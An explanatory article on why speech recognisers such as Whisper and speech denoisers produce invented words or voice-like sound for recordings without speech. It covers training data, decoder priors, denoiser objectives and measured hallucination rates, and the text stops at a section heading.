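# How speech models respond to sounds that are not speech

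## Speech recognisers, speech denoisers and input they were not trained for

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. A speech denoiser, also called a speech enhancement model, removes the noise from a recording of somebody talking. Developers train both kinds of model almost entirely on recordings that contain speech, and when a recording contains none, both can produce words or voice-like sounds that were not there. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper transcribing background music as "thank you for watching". Whisper also produces sentences from silence. A post by lazerwalker (2023) described how Adobe Podcast's Enhance tool, a denoiser, turned wordless Game Boy music into something like a voice.

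### From sound to text

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings. Whisper, the speech recogniser introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), uses 16,000 readings per second. The software first converts them into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. It measures the energy in 80 frequency bands over 25-millisecond windows, with a new window starting every 10 milliseconds. Whisper processes exactly 30 seconds at a time, so the grid has 3,000 columns and 80 rows. The software pads shorter clips with silence, adding 29 seconds to the end of a one-second recording.

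A neural network called the encoder then turns the grid into 1,500 vectors (lists of numbers), each of which describes a moment of sound in the light of what surrounds it. A second network, the decoder, writes the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, X)

Here X is the audio, yᵢ is the next token and y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the tokens already written. The simplest procedure adds the most probable token to the text and repeats this until the most probable token is the one that marks the end of the transcript.

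The decoder's next word depends on both the sound and the words before it. After "thank you for", "watching" is a likely continuation even without considering the sound. In their survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) describe this as an implicit language model that the decoder learns from its training transcripts, and note that it often makes such recognisers more accurate. Radford and colleagues suspect that Whisper's robustness comes partly from its strong decoder, though they had not tested how much.

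For training data they collected 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and its accompanying transcripts. Such labels are "weak" because nobody checked each one against the sound. The team filtered the collection, for example by removing transcripts that looked like the output of other recognisers. They then cut the audio into thirty-second segments and paired each with the matching part of the transcript. They kept segments without speech but sampled them less often. According to the model card for OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, this later version was trained on 1 million hours of weakly labelled audio and 4 million hours that an earlier Whisper had transcribed.

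Whisper can signal that nobody is talking. Before the text, its decoder produces a few control tokens, one of which names the language. Radford and colleagues trained the model to put a no-speech token in that place when a segment contains no speech. They found that this token's probability was not enough by itself to identify such segments, so their procedure for long recordings combines two thresholds, a no-speech probability of 0.6 and an average log-probability of −1 for the text tokens (a low value means that the model gave its own words little probability).

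Once the decoder has moved on to the text, it can leave the transcript empty only by producing the end-of-transcript token first. Whisper's standard settings block that token in first position. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) removed the block, and Whisper wrote words over non-speech clips just as often, because some ordinary word usually still scored higher than the end token. Zolkepli goes further, writing of Whisper that "silence is not a token it can emit". This fairly describes the text-writing stage, but it leaves out the no-speech token.

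Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a recogniser design that does not use such a decoder. The network labels each short frame of audio with a letter or a special blank, and a fixed rule then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks, so CC-A-TT, with dashes for blanks, becomes CAT. If every frame gets a blank, the transcript is empty. Blanks are routine even on ordinary speech. *Audio-3DVG* (2025), a paper on finding objects in 3D scenes from spoken descriptions, describes CTC output as mostly blank with sharp peaks where the letters fall. The label for one frame also does not depend on the labels already given to others, so outputting the first half of a stock phrase does not make the second half more likely. As a result, CTC recognisers often need a separate language model to reach competitive accuracy, as Tabrej and colleagues explain.

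A CTC model can produce an empty transcript through its normal procedure, whereas Whisper can do so only through an exception to its own. This does not guarantee that a CTC model will label a barking dog as blank.

### How a denoiser learns

Training data for a denoiser are easier to make because nobody has to transcribe the speech. The developer adds noise to a clean recording of speech, and the network learns to turn the mixture back into the clean recording, which is called the target. The MathWorks tutorial *Denoise Speech Using Deep Learning Networks* takes a random stretch of washing-machine noise as long as the speech clip, scales it to the same power as the speech and adds it to the clip.

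Engineers express the balance between speech and noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels. Equal power is 0 dB, and every 10 dB below that makes the noise ten times more powerful relative to the speech. Shetu, Habets and Brendel (2026), in *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement*, built two training sets of about 1,000 hours each, one with random SNRs between −5 and 30 dB and a harder one with SNRs between −25 and 0 dB. At −25 dB the noise has some 300 times the power of the speech, but the target output is still a clean voice. A network trained this way learns to return silence in the pauses between words, but its training data includes no examples where the entire output should be silent unless the developer deliberately adds them.

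Discriminative denoisers learn to predict the clean recording from the noisy one. During training, a program compares the network's output with the clean recording and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The trained network always produces the same output for a given noisy input. The usual complaint about these models is that they distort speech, which Shetu and colleagues name as a main reason why researchers have turned to generative methods.

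A generative denoiser learns the range of clean speech that could underlie a noisy recording, and produces one plausible sample from it. Diffusion models do this by refining a noisy signal over many small steps. Generative adversarial networks usually need only one step; in training, a second network learns to distinguish real clean speech from the denoiser's output, and the denoiser learns to make that harder. Both kinds of model can supply a consonant that the noise wiped out, but the speaker may not have made that consonant. Discriminative and generative denoisers differ in their training but can use the same network; Shetu and colleagues trained one network, NCSN++, both ways.

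### No speech, buried speech and unusual speech

Out-of-distribution input is input of a kind that was absent or rare in a model's training data, so the same recording can be out-of-distribution for one model but not for another. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser that had learned transcription from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks read by volunteers. Both had an error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On recordings of dinner parties, the error rate was 65.8% for wav2vec 2.0 and 25.5% for Whisper, which had not trained on either collection.

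Audio without speech is a borderline case of input that Whisper was not trained for, since its training data included some. Many other recognisers were trained on little, if any. As Zolkepli points out, people who compile speech collections cut the recordings to the parts where somebody talks.

Non-speech input contains no spoken words, so its correct transcript is empty. Examples are silence, room tone (the faint hum of an empty room), traffic, instrumental music and a dog barking. OpenAI's Whisper is not the only recogniser that produces text for such input. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's model, includes a test on noise clips without speech. Three recent recognisers (Qwen3-ASR, Funasr-ASR and Seed-ASR) each produced text for at least a quarter of the clips.

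Noisy speech differs from noise alone because it contains words, which the recogniser should transcribe. Whisper does this fairly well. When Radford and colleagues added pub chatter to LibriSpeech recordings, many of the 14 rival models did better than Whisper while the noise was faint, but Whisper beat all of them once the SNR fell below 10 dB. A recogniser can therefore handle noisy speech well even if it handles noise alone badly, so a test of one is no evidence about the other. The distinction blurs when the noise is so strong that no listener could make out a word. The correct transcript would then be empty or mark the passage as unintelligible.

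Unusual speech, such as whispering or an unfamiliar accent, may be perfectly audible and still be difficult for a recogniser. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, treat noise and accent as separate sources of difficulty. They note that a recogniser trained only on adults who speak a standard variety has trouble transcribing children and speakers of regional or ethnic dialects. The right output is again what the person said, and an empty transcript would be a serious failure because it would leave out a real person's speech.

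Real recordings can combine unusual speech with stretches of non-speech. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection on the language disorder aphasia. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and the rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses. Aphasic speech is itself unusual, but the result fits the idea that the pauses contribute to these errors.

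The right output is less clear-cut for a denoiser. Given speech in noise, it should return the speech, and given only the sound of a washing machine, it should return silence. With music, the right output depends on what the user wants. Someone clearing a café's background music from an interview would want it removed, while a musician cleaning up a home recording would want it kept. Speech denoisers pose the same problem for biologists, whose signal is the animal's call. *Biodenoising* (Miron, Keen and colleagues, 2024) lists wind, rain, snapping shrimp and the animal's own movements as noise. It also explains that the method used to train speech denoisers can't simply be copied, because it relies on large amounts of clean, isolated recordings, which do not exist for most animals. A model trained with only speech as its target has one user's definition of noise built in. But if the input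 is Game Boy music, silence and the untouched music are both defensible outputs, whereas invented speech is not, because it is hard to think of a user who would want it.

### Hallucination, mishearing and word error rate

A recogniser mishears when it writes "fifteen" for "fifty", an error that a sound in the recording explains. A hallucination is output that nothing in the input supports, whether words or, from a denoiser, voice-like sound. Radford and colleagues made the same distinction among Whisper's remaining errors. Larger versions of the model confused similar-sounding words less and less, but transcripts unrelated to the audio were more persistent. An early version also tended to guess speakers' names, because many training transcripts included them although the audio seldom did. These guesses were plausible but almost always wrong, and a short round of further training on transcripts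 without such names eliminated them.

Some researchers use the word "hallucination" more narrowly. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) reserves it for coherent sentences that the speaker never said, and counts repetition and garbled fragments as other kinds of failure. Deciding which errors are hallucinations requires judgement when a recording contains speech, and can be difficult. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that the correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any text is a hallucination.

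The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is of little help with any of this. Word error rate (WER) compares the transcript with a reference, a correct transcript that a person has usually prepared:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words and N the number of words spoken. If a nurse says "take the blue tablets after lunch" and the recogniser writes "new" for "blue", the WER is one in six, or about 17%. If the recogniser instead gets every word right but adds "today" at the end, the WER is the same. Borodin and colleagues point out that WER does not distinguish fabricated words from misrecognised ones.

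If a clip contains no spoken words, N is zero and the WER is undefined, however much the recogniser writes. Adding up the errors over the whole test set before dividing avoids the zero, but the result means little because it depends heavily on how much speech the rest of the test contains. Ten invented words over a silent clip raise the WER by one percentage point if the rest of the test contains 1,000 spoken words, and by ten points if it contains 100. The same limit applies to denoiser studies. Shetu and colleagues looked for hallucination by transcribing the denoised audio with a small Whisper model and computing the WER, which is possible only because their test clips contain speech.

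On audio without speech, a recogniser's hallucination rate is the share of clips for which it returns a non-empty transcript. Studies differ on whether, for example, a transcript containing only a full stop counts as non-empty.

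## Why a model trained on speech may return speech for any sound

Two things determine which text a recogniser should return: how well each candidate text accounts for the sound, and how common that text is. Bayes' rule, the basic formula for updating probabilities on evidence, combines them:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) × P(Y) / P(X)

Y is a complete transcript and X is the audio. P(Y) is the prior, the probability the model assigns to Y before using the recording. P(X | Y) is the likelihood, the probability of this audio if somebody said Y. P(X) is the same for every candidate transcript, so it doesn't affect which one is most probable.

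Suppose "fifty" is three times as common as "fifteen" in the training transcripts, but a recording fits "fifteen" ten times as well. "Fifteen" is then more likely, by ten to three. If a passing lorry drowns out the end of the word, so that the recording fits both equally well, "fifty" is more likely, by three to one, because it is more common. When a recording fits every text equally well, P(X | Y) is the same for every Y and cancels out, leaving P(Y | X) = P(Y), so the output depends only on the prior. Zolkepli explains Whisper's hallucinations by saying that when the sound provides little or no information, the decoder relies on its prior and produces fluent sentences, as it was trained to do.

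This explanation is incomplete, because the empty transcript is also a candidate and fits the sound of a fan far better than any sentence does. A recogniser that had learned the likelihoods correctly would return nothing. The prior would dominate only if the model had learned too little about wordless audio, or had learned from wrong labels.

### The best single guess

A hypothetical training set includes 100 wordless clips. Thirty are labelled "thank you", perhaps because a closing subtitle stayed on screen over the music. Twenty have an empty transcript, and the other 50 each have a different text. If the model cannot tell these clips apart, it has to give all of them the same set of probabilities. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the clip's label. For these clips, the cross-entropy is lowest when the probabilities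 match the label frequencies, which are 0.3 for "thank you", 0.2 for the empty transcript and 0.01 for each of the other texts. Software that picks the most probable text then returns "thank you" for all 100 clips, although 70 of them had a different label.

Whisper's simplest procedure picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable whole text. If 35 of the 50 other texts begin with "I", then "I" is the most probable first word, and the transcript becomes one of the rare texts. In practice, a few stock phrases dominate, as in the simpler version.

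Whisper's confidence threshold would not filter out the invented "thank you". The probability of "thank" is 0.3, which has a natural logarithm of about −1.2. Once the decoder has written "thank", "you" is almost certain, so its log probability is near 0. The average over the two words is about −0.6, above the threshold of −1, so Whisper would keep the text even if the no-speech probability were high.

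Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested a parallel idea with written questions instead of audio. They call the best answer that ignores the question an intelligent "blind guess". They further trained the language model Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. For questions unfamiliar to the model, half of the training answers were B and half were C. On new questions, the less familiar the question was, the closer the model's probabilities came to that even split between B and C. When the training answers were spread evenly over the four letters, the probabilities approached a quarter each.

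In a second experiment, the team labelled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model increasingly gave that answer to new questions outside its knowledge. When they spread the same number of "I don't know" labels across familiar and unfamiliar questions, the model's answers no longer depended on familiarity. If recognisers behave similarly, adding empty transcripts will help only if they are paired with wordless clips. But a recogniser is a different kind of model, and the comparison assumes that wordless audio is unfamiliar to it in the way that an obscure trivia question is unfamiliar to Llama.

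Many recognisers were trained on so few wordless clips that they had little chance to learn even a blind guess for them. Developers often train a smaller recogniser on transcripts that Whisper produced, after filtering out the ones that look hallucinated. Zolkepli argues that this filter removes the evidence of the failure, and that the smaller model is trained on almost no examples whose correct transcript is empty, so its prior comes almost entirely from speech.

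### What a decoder writes without the audio

One way to estimate that prior is to run the decoder with the audio cut off. Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, define a recogniser's internal language model as the probability that it gives to a text when one averages over all possible audio. Nobody can compute that average, so they approximate it. At each step the decoder combines a vector f, which carries the audio, with a vector g, which carries the text so far:

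P(next token | audio, text so far) = softmax[J(f + g)]

J stands for the decoder's remaining layers, and softmax turns their scores into probabilities. Setting f to zero leaves softmax[J(g)], which depends only on the text. The approximation is good if J(f + g) is close to J(f) + J(g).

To adapt recognisers to new subject matter, they subtracted the internal language model's score from the recogniser's and added the score of a language model trained on the new kind of text. They had trained their encoder–decoder recogniser on 30,000 hours of Microsoft data, such as voice searches, dictation and meetings. On clean audiobook recordings, its word error rate was 8.61%. Adding a language model trained on books reduced this to 5.33%, and also subtracting the internal one reduced it to 4.87%. The extra gain suggests that a recogniser's training texts bias its output even when somebody is speaking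 clearly.

From the same experiments, Meng and colleagues also conclude that the decoder in their encoder–decoder model does not work well as a language model without its encoder. This counts against the simple picture in which the decoder can produce fluent text by itself and the audio only constrains it. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about real text; a perplexity of 100 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. With the audio set to zero, the encoder–decoder model had a perplexity of 796.7, compared with 30.1 for a separate language model trained on the same transcripts and about 4,000 for pure guessing. A transducer, a recogniser with a separate network that reads only the text written so far, did much better at 99.4.

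Whisper's decoder may be a stronger language model than the one Meng's team tested, which had two layers, whereas the decoder in Whisper large-v3 has 32. Training also affects how well a recogniser models language. *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Meng, Kanda and colleagues, 2021) added a training objective that makes a recogniser form a standalone language model inside its existing parts, without loss of accuracy.

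Zeroing the audio is also an imperfect substitute for a recording of a fan, because the recording still produces encoder output, which may push the decoder towards some words or towards stopping. The decoder is unlikely to have received all-zero input in training, so the zeros are themselves out of distribution. For the transducer, the method excludes the blank, so the estimate cannot show whether the model would have output no words. Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, caution more generally that such estimates may not always be accurate.

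### Averaging or choosing: the case of denoisers

A denoiser has no transcripts, but its training leaves a similar gap. Let x now be the clean speech and y the noisy recording. Shetu and colleagues set out what each type of denoiser minimises in training, with E for the average over the training data:

- Discriminative: E[ℓ(x, F(y))]. F is the network and ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference.
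- Diffusion: E‖ε − S(xₜ, y, t)‖². The training program moves the clean speech part of the way towards the noisy recording and adds random noise ε, which gives xₜ. The network S learns to predict ε.
- Flow matching: E‖v(xₜ, y, t) − u‖². The network v learns the direction u that leads from the noisy recording to the clean one. For a straight path, u is x − y.
- Generative adversarial: min over θ, max over φ of E[L_D(φ, x, y)] + E[L_G(φ, θ, y)]. θ stands for the denoiser's parameters and φ for those of the second network that judges its output.

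If every x in the training data is speech, no term in these formulas determines the model's output for a recording without a voice.

A toy model shows what can happen then. Clean speech is a single number, +1 or −1, each equally often. The denoiser receives y = x + noise, where the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of y is proportional to exp(−(y − 1)²/2) if x is +1 and to exp(−(y + 1)²/2) if x is −1. Dividing one by the other gives e²ʸ, and so

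P(x = +1 | y) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ʸ)

The estimate with the least squared error is the average of +1 and −1 weighted by their probabilities, which equals tanh(y), the hyperbolic tangent of y.

An observation of y = 0.1 gives almost no information about x. The least-error estimate is 0.10, which is near silence. A generative denoiser instead draws a sample and returns a full-strength +1 (with probability 55%) or −1 (45%). Its output is always plausible speech, whether or not it is correct. Shetu and colleagues saw generative denoisers invent more once the noise almost masked the speech, below about −7 dB.

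A discriminative denoiser's quiet output in this example depends on the choice of squared error. With absolute error, the best estimate is the median, which is +1 here, at full strength. Another common measure, the scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, ignores how loud the output is, so it also gives no reason to expect near-silence.

At y = 5, even the estimate that minimizes squared error is 0.9999, and the generative denoiser returns +1 with near certainty. If the true value is +1, the noise must be 4, and noise at least that large occurs about once in 30,000 draws. If the true value is −1, the noise must be 6, which occurs about once in a billion draws. Both explanations are very unlikely, but Bayes' rule compares them only with each other, with no option to reject both, and +1 is about 22,000 times as probable as −1.

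Adding silence to the training data would not fix this. If x can also be 0, with the same noise on top, an observation of 5 requires noise of 5, which is even less probable than noise of 4. Adding loud recordings without speech does fix it. Suppose that in one training example out of a hundred, x is 0 and the noise has a variance of 25. At y = 5, the probability that there is no speech rises to 88% and the least-error estimate falls to 0.12. A real denoiser can use the pattern of a sound as well as its loudness, so it may avoid a mistake that is unavoidable in the toy model.

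### Growing confidence or a constant answer

The toy model contains no neural network, and neural networks do not apply Bayes' rule explicitly. Two general results about how trained networks respond to unfamiliar input appear to disagree.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that classifiers built from ReLUs can assign a probability close to 100% to one class when an input is far from the training data. ReLUs are units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into 0. A network built from them divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and each class's score is a linear function of the input within a region. Multiplying an input by an ever larger number α eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes at a constant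 rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening. If two classes have scores of 2α and 1.5α, the leading class has a probability of 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The only condition is that no two classes have exactly the same rates in that region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

The theorem needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum value. The readings in a digital recording also have a maximum. Many speech models also contain layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network to a standard average and spread. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such step keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide, fully connected network within a fixed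 bound, however far the input is from the training data. In their tests on small networks, the output soon levelled off outside the training data when the network had layer normalisation, but continued the trend at the edge of the data indefinitely when it did not. A model with bounded scores can still be overconfident, because when there are only two scores, a gap of 5 between them gives the higher one a probability of 99.3%.

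Hein's result would imply that a recogniser assigns a confident label to a sound that is extreme enough, but it does not determine which label. In a CTC recogniser, it could be the blank label.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs often drift towards one constant answer as inputs become less familiar. The constant is the best answer that a network could give without looking at its input:

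f* = the value of f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

L is the training loss and the yᵢ are the N training labels. For a classifier, f* is the list of label frequencies in the whole training set, so it is again a blind guess. The team trained networks on eight datasets of images and product reviews, and tested them on unfamiliar material such as blurred photos and sketches. They measured unfamiliarity by training a small classifier to tell the test data from the training data. The better this classifier did, the closer the networks' outputs generally were to f*.

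The researchers traced the drift to the networks' weights. Training tunes the weights to the directions in which the training examples vary. An unfamiliar input lies partly outside those directions, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are constants that the network adds at each layer. In the networks they examined, the combined effect of the biases was close to f*. Networks with layer normalisation followed the same pattern. The supporting proof covers the simpler case of deep ReLU networks with two classes and infinitesimal training steps.

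The drift has known exceptions. In one test, adding random specks to photos of faces moved a network's age estimates away from the constant answer, towards higher ages. The researchers suspect that the network had learned to treat rough texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, a sound without words could contain a feature that a recogniser uses to identify speech, such as the steady pitch of a vowel. The recogniser might then produce specific words instead of its default ones.

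The drift's effect on non-speech input depends on the recogniser's design. An encoder–decoder model with few empty transcripts in its training data would begin with a common opening word and continue in the usual way. A CTC model would instead return no text, because its best constant answer is probably blank in most frames, as there are usually many more frames than letters.

An experiment in the same paper shows that a model may never decline to answer if declining was never the right answer in training. The task was to name the object in a photo or abstain, with a reward of +1 for a correct name, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An ordinary classifier never abstained, however unfamiliar the photos, because abstaining was never the correct label. A second network learned to predict the reward for each option. With ten kinds of object, its best prediction if it ignored the photo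 would be −3.5 for every name (a one-in-ten chance of +1 and a nine-in-ten chance of −4) and 0 for abstaining. This network abstained more often as the photos became noisier. A recogniser trained only on speech resembles the ordinary classifier, because an empty transcript was never the correct output in its training.

The two results are compatible because they concern different departures from the training data. Hein's theorem covers inputs whose values grow without limit, while Kang's experiments used inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar content. Music or traffic at normal volume seems closer to Kang's case, though neither team tested a speech recogniser. A confidence threshold might catch the drift towards a constant answer that Kang found, but it cannot catch a model that becomes certain, as in Hein's theorem.

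### Why unlikely input is hard to reject

Training a second model to estimate how probable a recording is as speech, and rejecting recordings with low scores, may not filter out other sounds, because unfamiliar data can score higher than the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on small photos of animals and vehicles, then gave them pictures of house numbers. The score can be expressed in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New photos of the familiar kind needed 3.46 bits, house numbers 2.39, and plain images of a single colour 0.59. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference.

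The paper's explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the photos, with about the same average brightness and less variation. For an example with sound, suppose a model has learned that each of a recording's 1,000 readings follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of the density contains a term −x²/2 for each reading x. This term averages −0.5 for a typical training recording and −0.125 for one with half the amplitude. Over 1,000 readings, the quieter recording's log density is higher by 375, so its density is e³⁷⁵ times as high, even though the model would practically never generate a recording that quiet. The paper's derivation is an approximation for one type of model and assumes equal averages, but it correctly predicted that greying the images would raise their likelihood.

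Shi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Deep Speech Prior?*, found the same problem with speech. They trained a generative model on clean speech and compared its scores for four kinds of sound. Clean speech scored well above noisy speech, as it should, but white noise also tended to score above noisy speech. Whispering babble, the sound of many people whispering at once, scored above clean speech. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because babble consists of voices and the scores were lower bounds on the likelihood.

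The team therefore repeated the study with a model whose likelihood they could compute exactly. They used it as a denoiser, adjusting the output step by step to make it more probable as speech while keeping the removed part consistent with white noise. Speech quality improved at first and then declined, while the likelihood kept rising past that of real clean speech. When they maximised the likelihood alone, the output faded to silence after thousands of steps. A denoiser may therefore erase a voice if it searches for the most probable speech, or invent one if it draws a sample instead.

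A more reliable detector would compare how well a recording fits speech with how well it fits other sounds. This comparison needs examples of other sounds, as does the loud-noise remedy in the toy model.

### Measuring distance from speech

"Far from speech" needs a definition before anyone can test these predictions. Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022), in *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, use sparsity, the degree to which a few moments or a few frequencies hold most of a sound's energy. They compute it with the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality:

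G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

The x values are n magnitudes and x̄ is their average. Four equal values give G = 0, while the values 4, 0, 0 and 0 give G = 0.75. The researchers calculate G over windows of 220 milliseconds, once across time and once across frequency, and average each set of results over the recording.

Every sound can thus be placed on a map whose axes show how concentrated its energy is in time and in frequency. A click is concentrated in time but spread over the frequencies, while a steady tone is concentrated in frequency but spread over time. Noise is spread out in both, and a short beep is concentrated in both. These sounds lie at the extremes of the map, and natural speech lies roughly in the centre. Adolfi and colleagues used the map to show how far various distortions moved speech from its usual area, and found that recognisers still worked in limited regions outside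 that area.

A sound can fall in the middle of the sparsity range without being speech. Dividing a speech recording into short stretches and playing each one backwards barely changes its sparsity, but if the stretches are long enough, neither people nor recognisers can make out the words. Some music may also fall in the middle. Sparsity can help in choosing a varied set of test sounds, but a given recogniser may easily ignore a click and be unable to ignore a sound much closer to speech.

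### From a tendency to a rate

Theory alone is not enough to predict how often real systems fail, so the rate has to be measured by running recognisers on recordings in which nobody speaks. In the example with 100 wordless clips, changing just six labels from "thank you" to empty leaves 26 empty transcripts and 24 thank-yous. Software that picks the most probable text then returns nothing for all 100 clips, and the hallucination rate falls from 100% to zero. OpenAI has not published Whisper's training transcripts, which would show whether empty was the most common label for wordless clips. Even with those transcripts, predicting the rate would also require knowing how well the encoder separates a fan from a voice and how the decoding settings affect the output.

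## What recognisers write when a recording has no speech

In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 recordings without speech. The model wrote text for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%.

Most of the recordings (253,278) came from AudioSet, a collection of tagged ten-second YouTube clips, and another 38,738 came from three smaller collections. The team used the tags to remove anything that might contain speech, singing or other human voices. They also removed all music because the tags did not reliably separate instrumental pieces from songs. In addition, they generated 9,301 clips of silence, white noise and pink noise (noise weighted towards the low frequencies), each lasting between 0.1 and 30 seconds.

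The filter's accuracy depended on the tags. Judging by the number of clips, the filter seems to have removed nothing from UrbanSound8K, one of the smaller collections, although it includes street music. UrbanSound8K makes up less than 3% of the total, so leaving it out would have changed the overall rate by at most two percentage points.

The team set the language to English so that Whisper could not switch to another, and set the temperature to zero so that the same clip always produced the same text. They counted a transcript as text only if it contained a letter or a number. Whisper wrote nothing or only punctuation for the remaining 59.7% of clips.

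### The stock phrases

Whisper looped in 9.1% of the transcripts with text. After collapsing these repetitions, Barański's team had 41,231 different texts. Only 1,270 of them occurred more than once, but those accounted for 67% of all cases. The fifteen most common were:

| Text | Share of all transcripts with text |
|---|---|
| thank you | 24.76% |
| thanks for watching | 10.32% |
| so | 3.80% |
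| thank you for watching | 2.58% |
| the | 2.50% |
| you | 2.24% |
| oh | 1.83% |
| okay | 0.94% |
| I'm sorry | 0.77% |
| oh my god | 0.69% |
| bye | 0.56% |
| I'm not sure what I'm doing here | 0.54% |
| uh | 0.53% |
| meow | 0.48% |
| subtitles by the Amara.org community | 0.46% |

The two most common texts make up 35% of all cases, and the ten most common make up just over half. Rarer texts included "hello everyone welcome to my channel" and at least one obscene threat.

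Barański and colleagues trace many of these phrases to Whisper's training on video transcripts. The subtitle credit is the clearest case because it appears on screen, but speakers have no reason to read it aloud. Whisper must therefore have learned it from training transcripts that did not match the sound. "Thank you" could come from the same source, but people also say it often, so its frequency alone is not enough to tell where Whisper learned it.

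The list is in English because the team allowed no other language. Zolkepli combined it with three other public lists into a collection covering 100 languages. The collection includes the Russian for "to be continued" and the Malay for "thank you for watching", which also sound like the end of a video.

### Kind of sound and length of clip

Barański's team compared kinds of sound using 8,272 ten-second clips from the part of AudioSet reserved for testing. The shares in the last two columns of the table are based only on transcripts that contain text, and the "30 most common" are those from the main test.

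| Kind of sound | Clips | With text | Looping | Among the 30 most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and background | 561 | 31.4% | 10.8% | 43.8% |
| Human, other than voices | 90 | 36.7% | 12.1% | 57.6% |
| Things | 4,171 | 39.4% | 10.1% | 29.8% |
| Animals | 1,114 | 40.2% | 21.0% | 31.7% |
| Nature | 694 | 44.2% | 11.4% | 20.2% |
| Ambiguous source | 1,642 | 48.9% | 12.1% | 35.4% |

Every kind of sound sometimes led to invented text, and the highest rate was only about one and a half times the lowest. The row for human sounds is based on 33 transcripts, so its high share of common phrases may be due to chance.

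This comparison did not include music, but Zolkepli tested large-v3 on 600 clips from the Free Music Archive without forcing a language, and it wrote words for 97.0% of them. The rate was lower for other sounds (89.9% of 1,168 clips) and for room tone (61.9% of 42 clips). The set-up was different, so these figures are not comparable with the 40.3%. If any of the songs contain singing, some of the words may be real.

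Clip length made a much bigger difference. Barański's team made fixed-length versions of 200 recordings by cutting the long ones and repeating the short ones. Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds.

The rates themselves are harder to trust. At their original lengths, the 200 recordings had a rate of 70.5%, well above the 40.3% for the whole collection. The ten-second clips in the comparison of sounds also had rates of 31% to 49% rather than 11.6%, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 200 recordings were evidently not typical, but this doesn't undermine the comparison between different lengths of the same recordings.

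Changing a recording's length usually also changed the text Whisper produced. Of the altered clips that produced text, only 18% to 31% produced the same text as the original recording, even ignoring repetitions. Whisper produced text most often at 1 and 30 seconds, and about 84% of the texts at those lengths were among the 30 most common, compared with 47% at 10 and 20 seconds.

The cause is unclear. Whisper's software pads short clips with silence, which might explain the first peak. When a developer cuts a video into 30-second segments for training, the last segment is usually shorter and needs padding, and it is also where "thanks for watching" tends to appear. Whisper may have learned to associate the padding with the phrase. Padding cannot explain the peak at 30 seconds, because a 30-second clip needs none.

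### Woof and meow

Whisper often wrote "woof" or "bark" for animal sounds, and "meow" appeared about 580 times in the main test. Writing "meow" for a recording of a cat is hardly a hallucination, because the word describes the sound, as subtitles for deaf viewers do. It is still an error in a transcript of what people said, because a reader of plain text can't tell whether "meow" describes a sound or is a word someone spoke.

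Reclassifying these cases would make little difference to the overall rate. Removing every "meow" transcript would lower it from 40.3% to 40.1%, and "woof" and "bark" were each rarer than "meow". Reclassifying could matter more for looping, which was about twice as common for animals as for other sounds. If a dog barks five times, a recogniser might write "woof" five times, and a program that looks for repeated text would flag this as a loop even though the count is accurate.

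These transcripts also show that Whisper's prior alone cannot fully explain its output, because a decoder that received no useful information from the encoder could not distinguish the sound of a cat from that of a drill.

### Wordless sound around real speech

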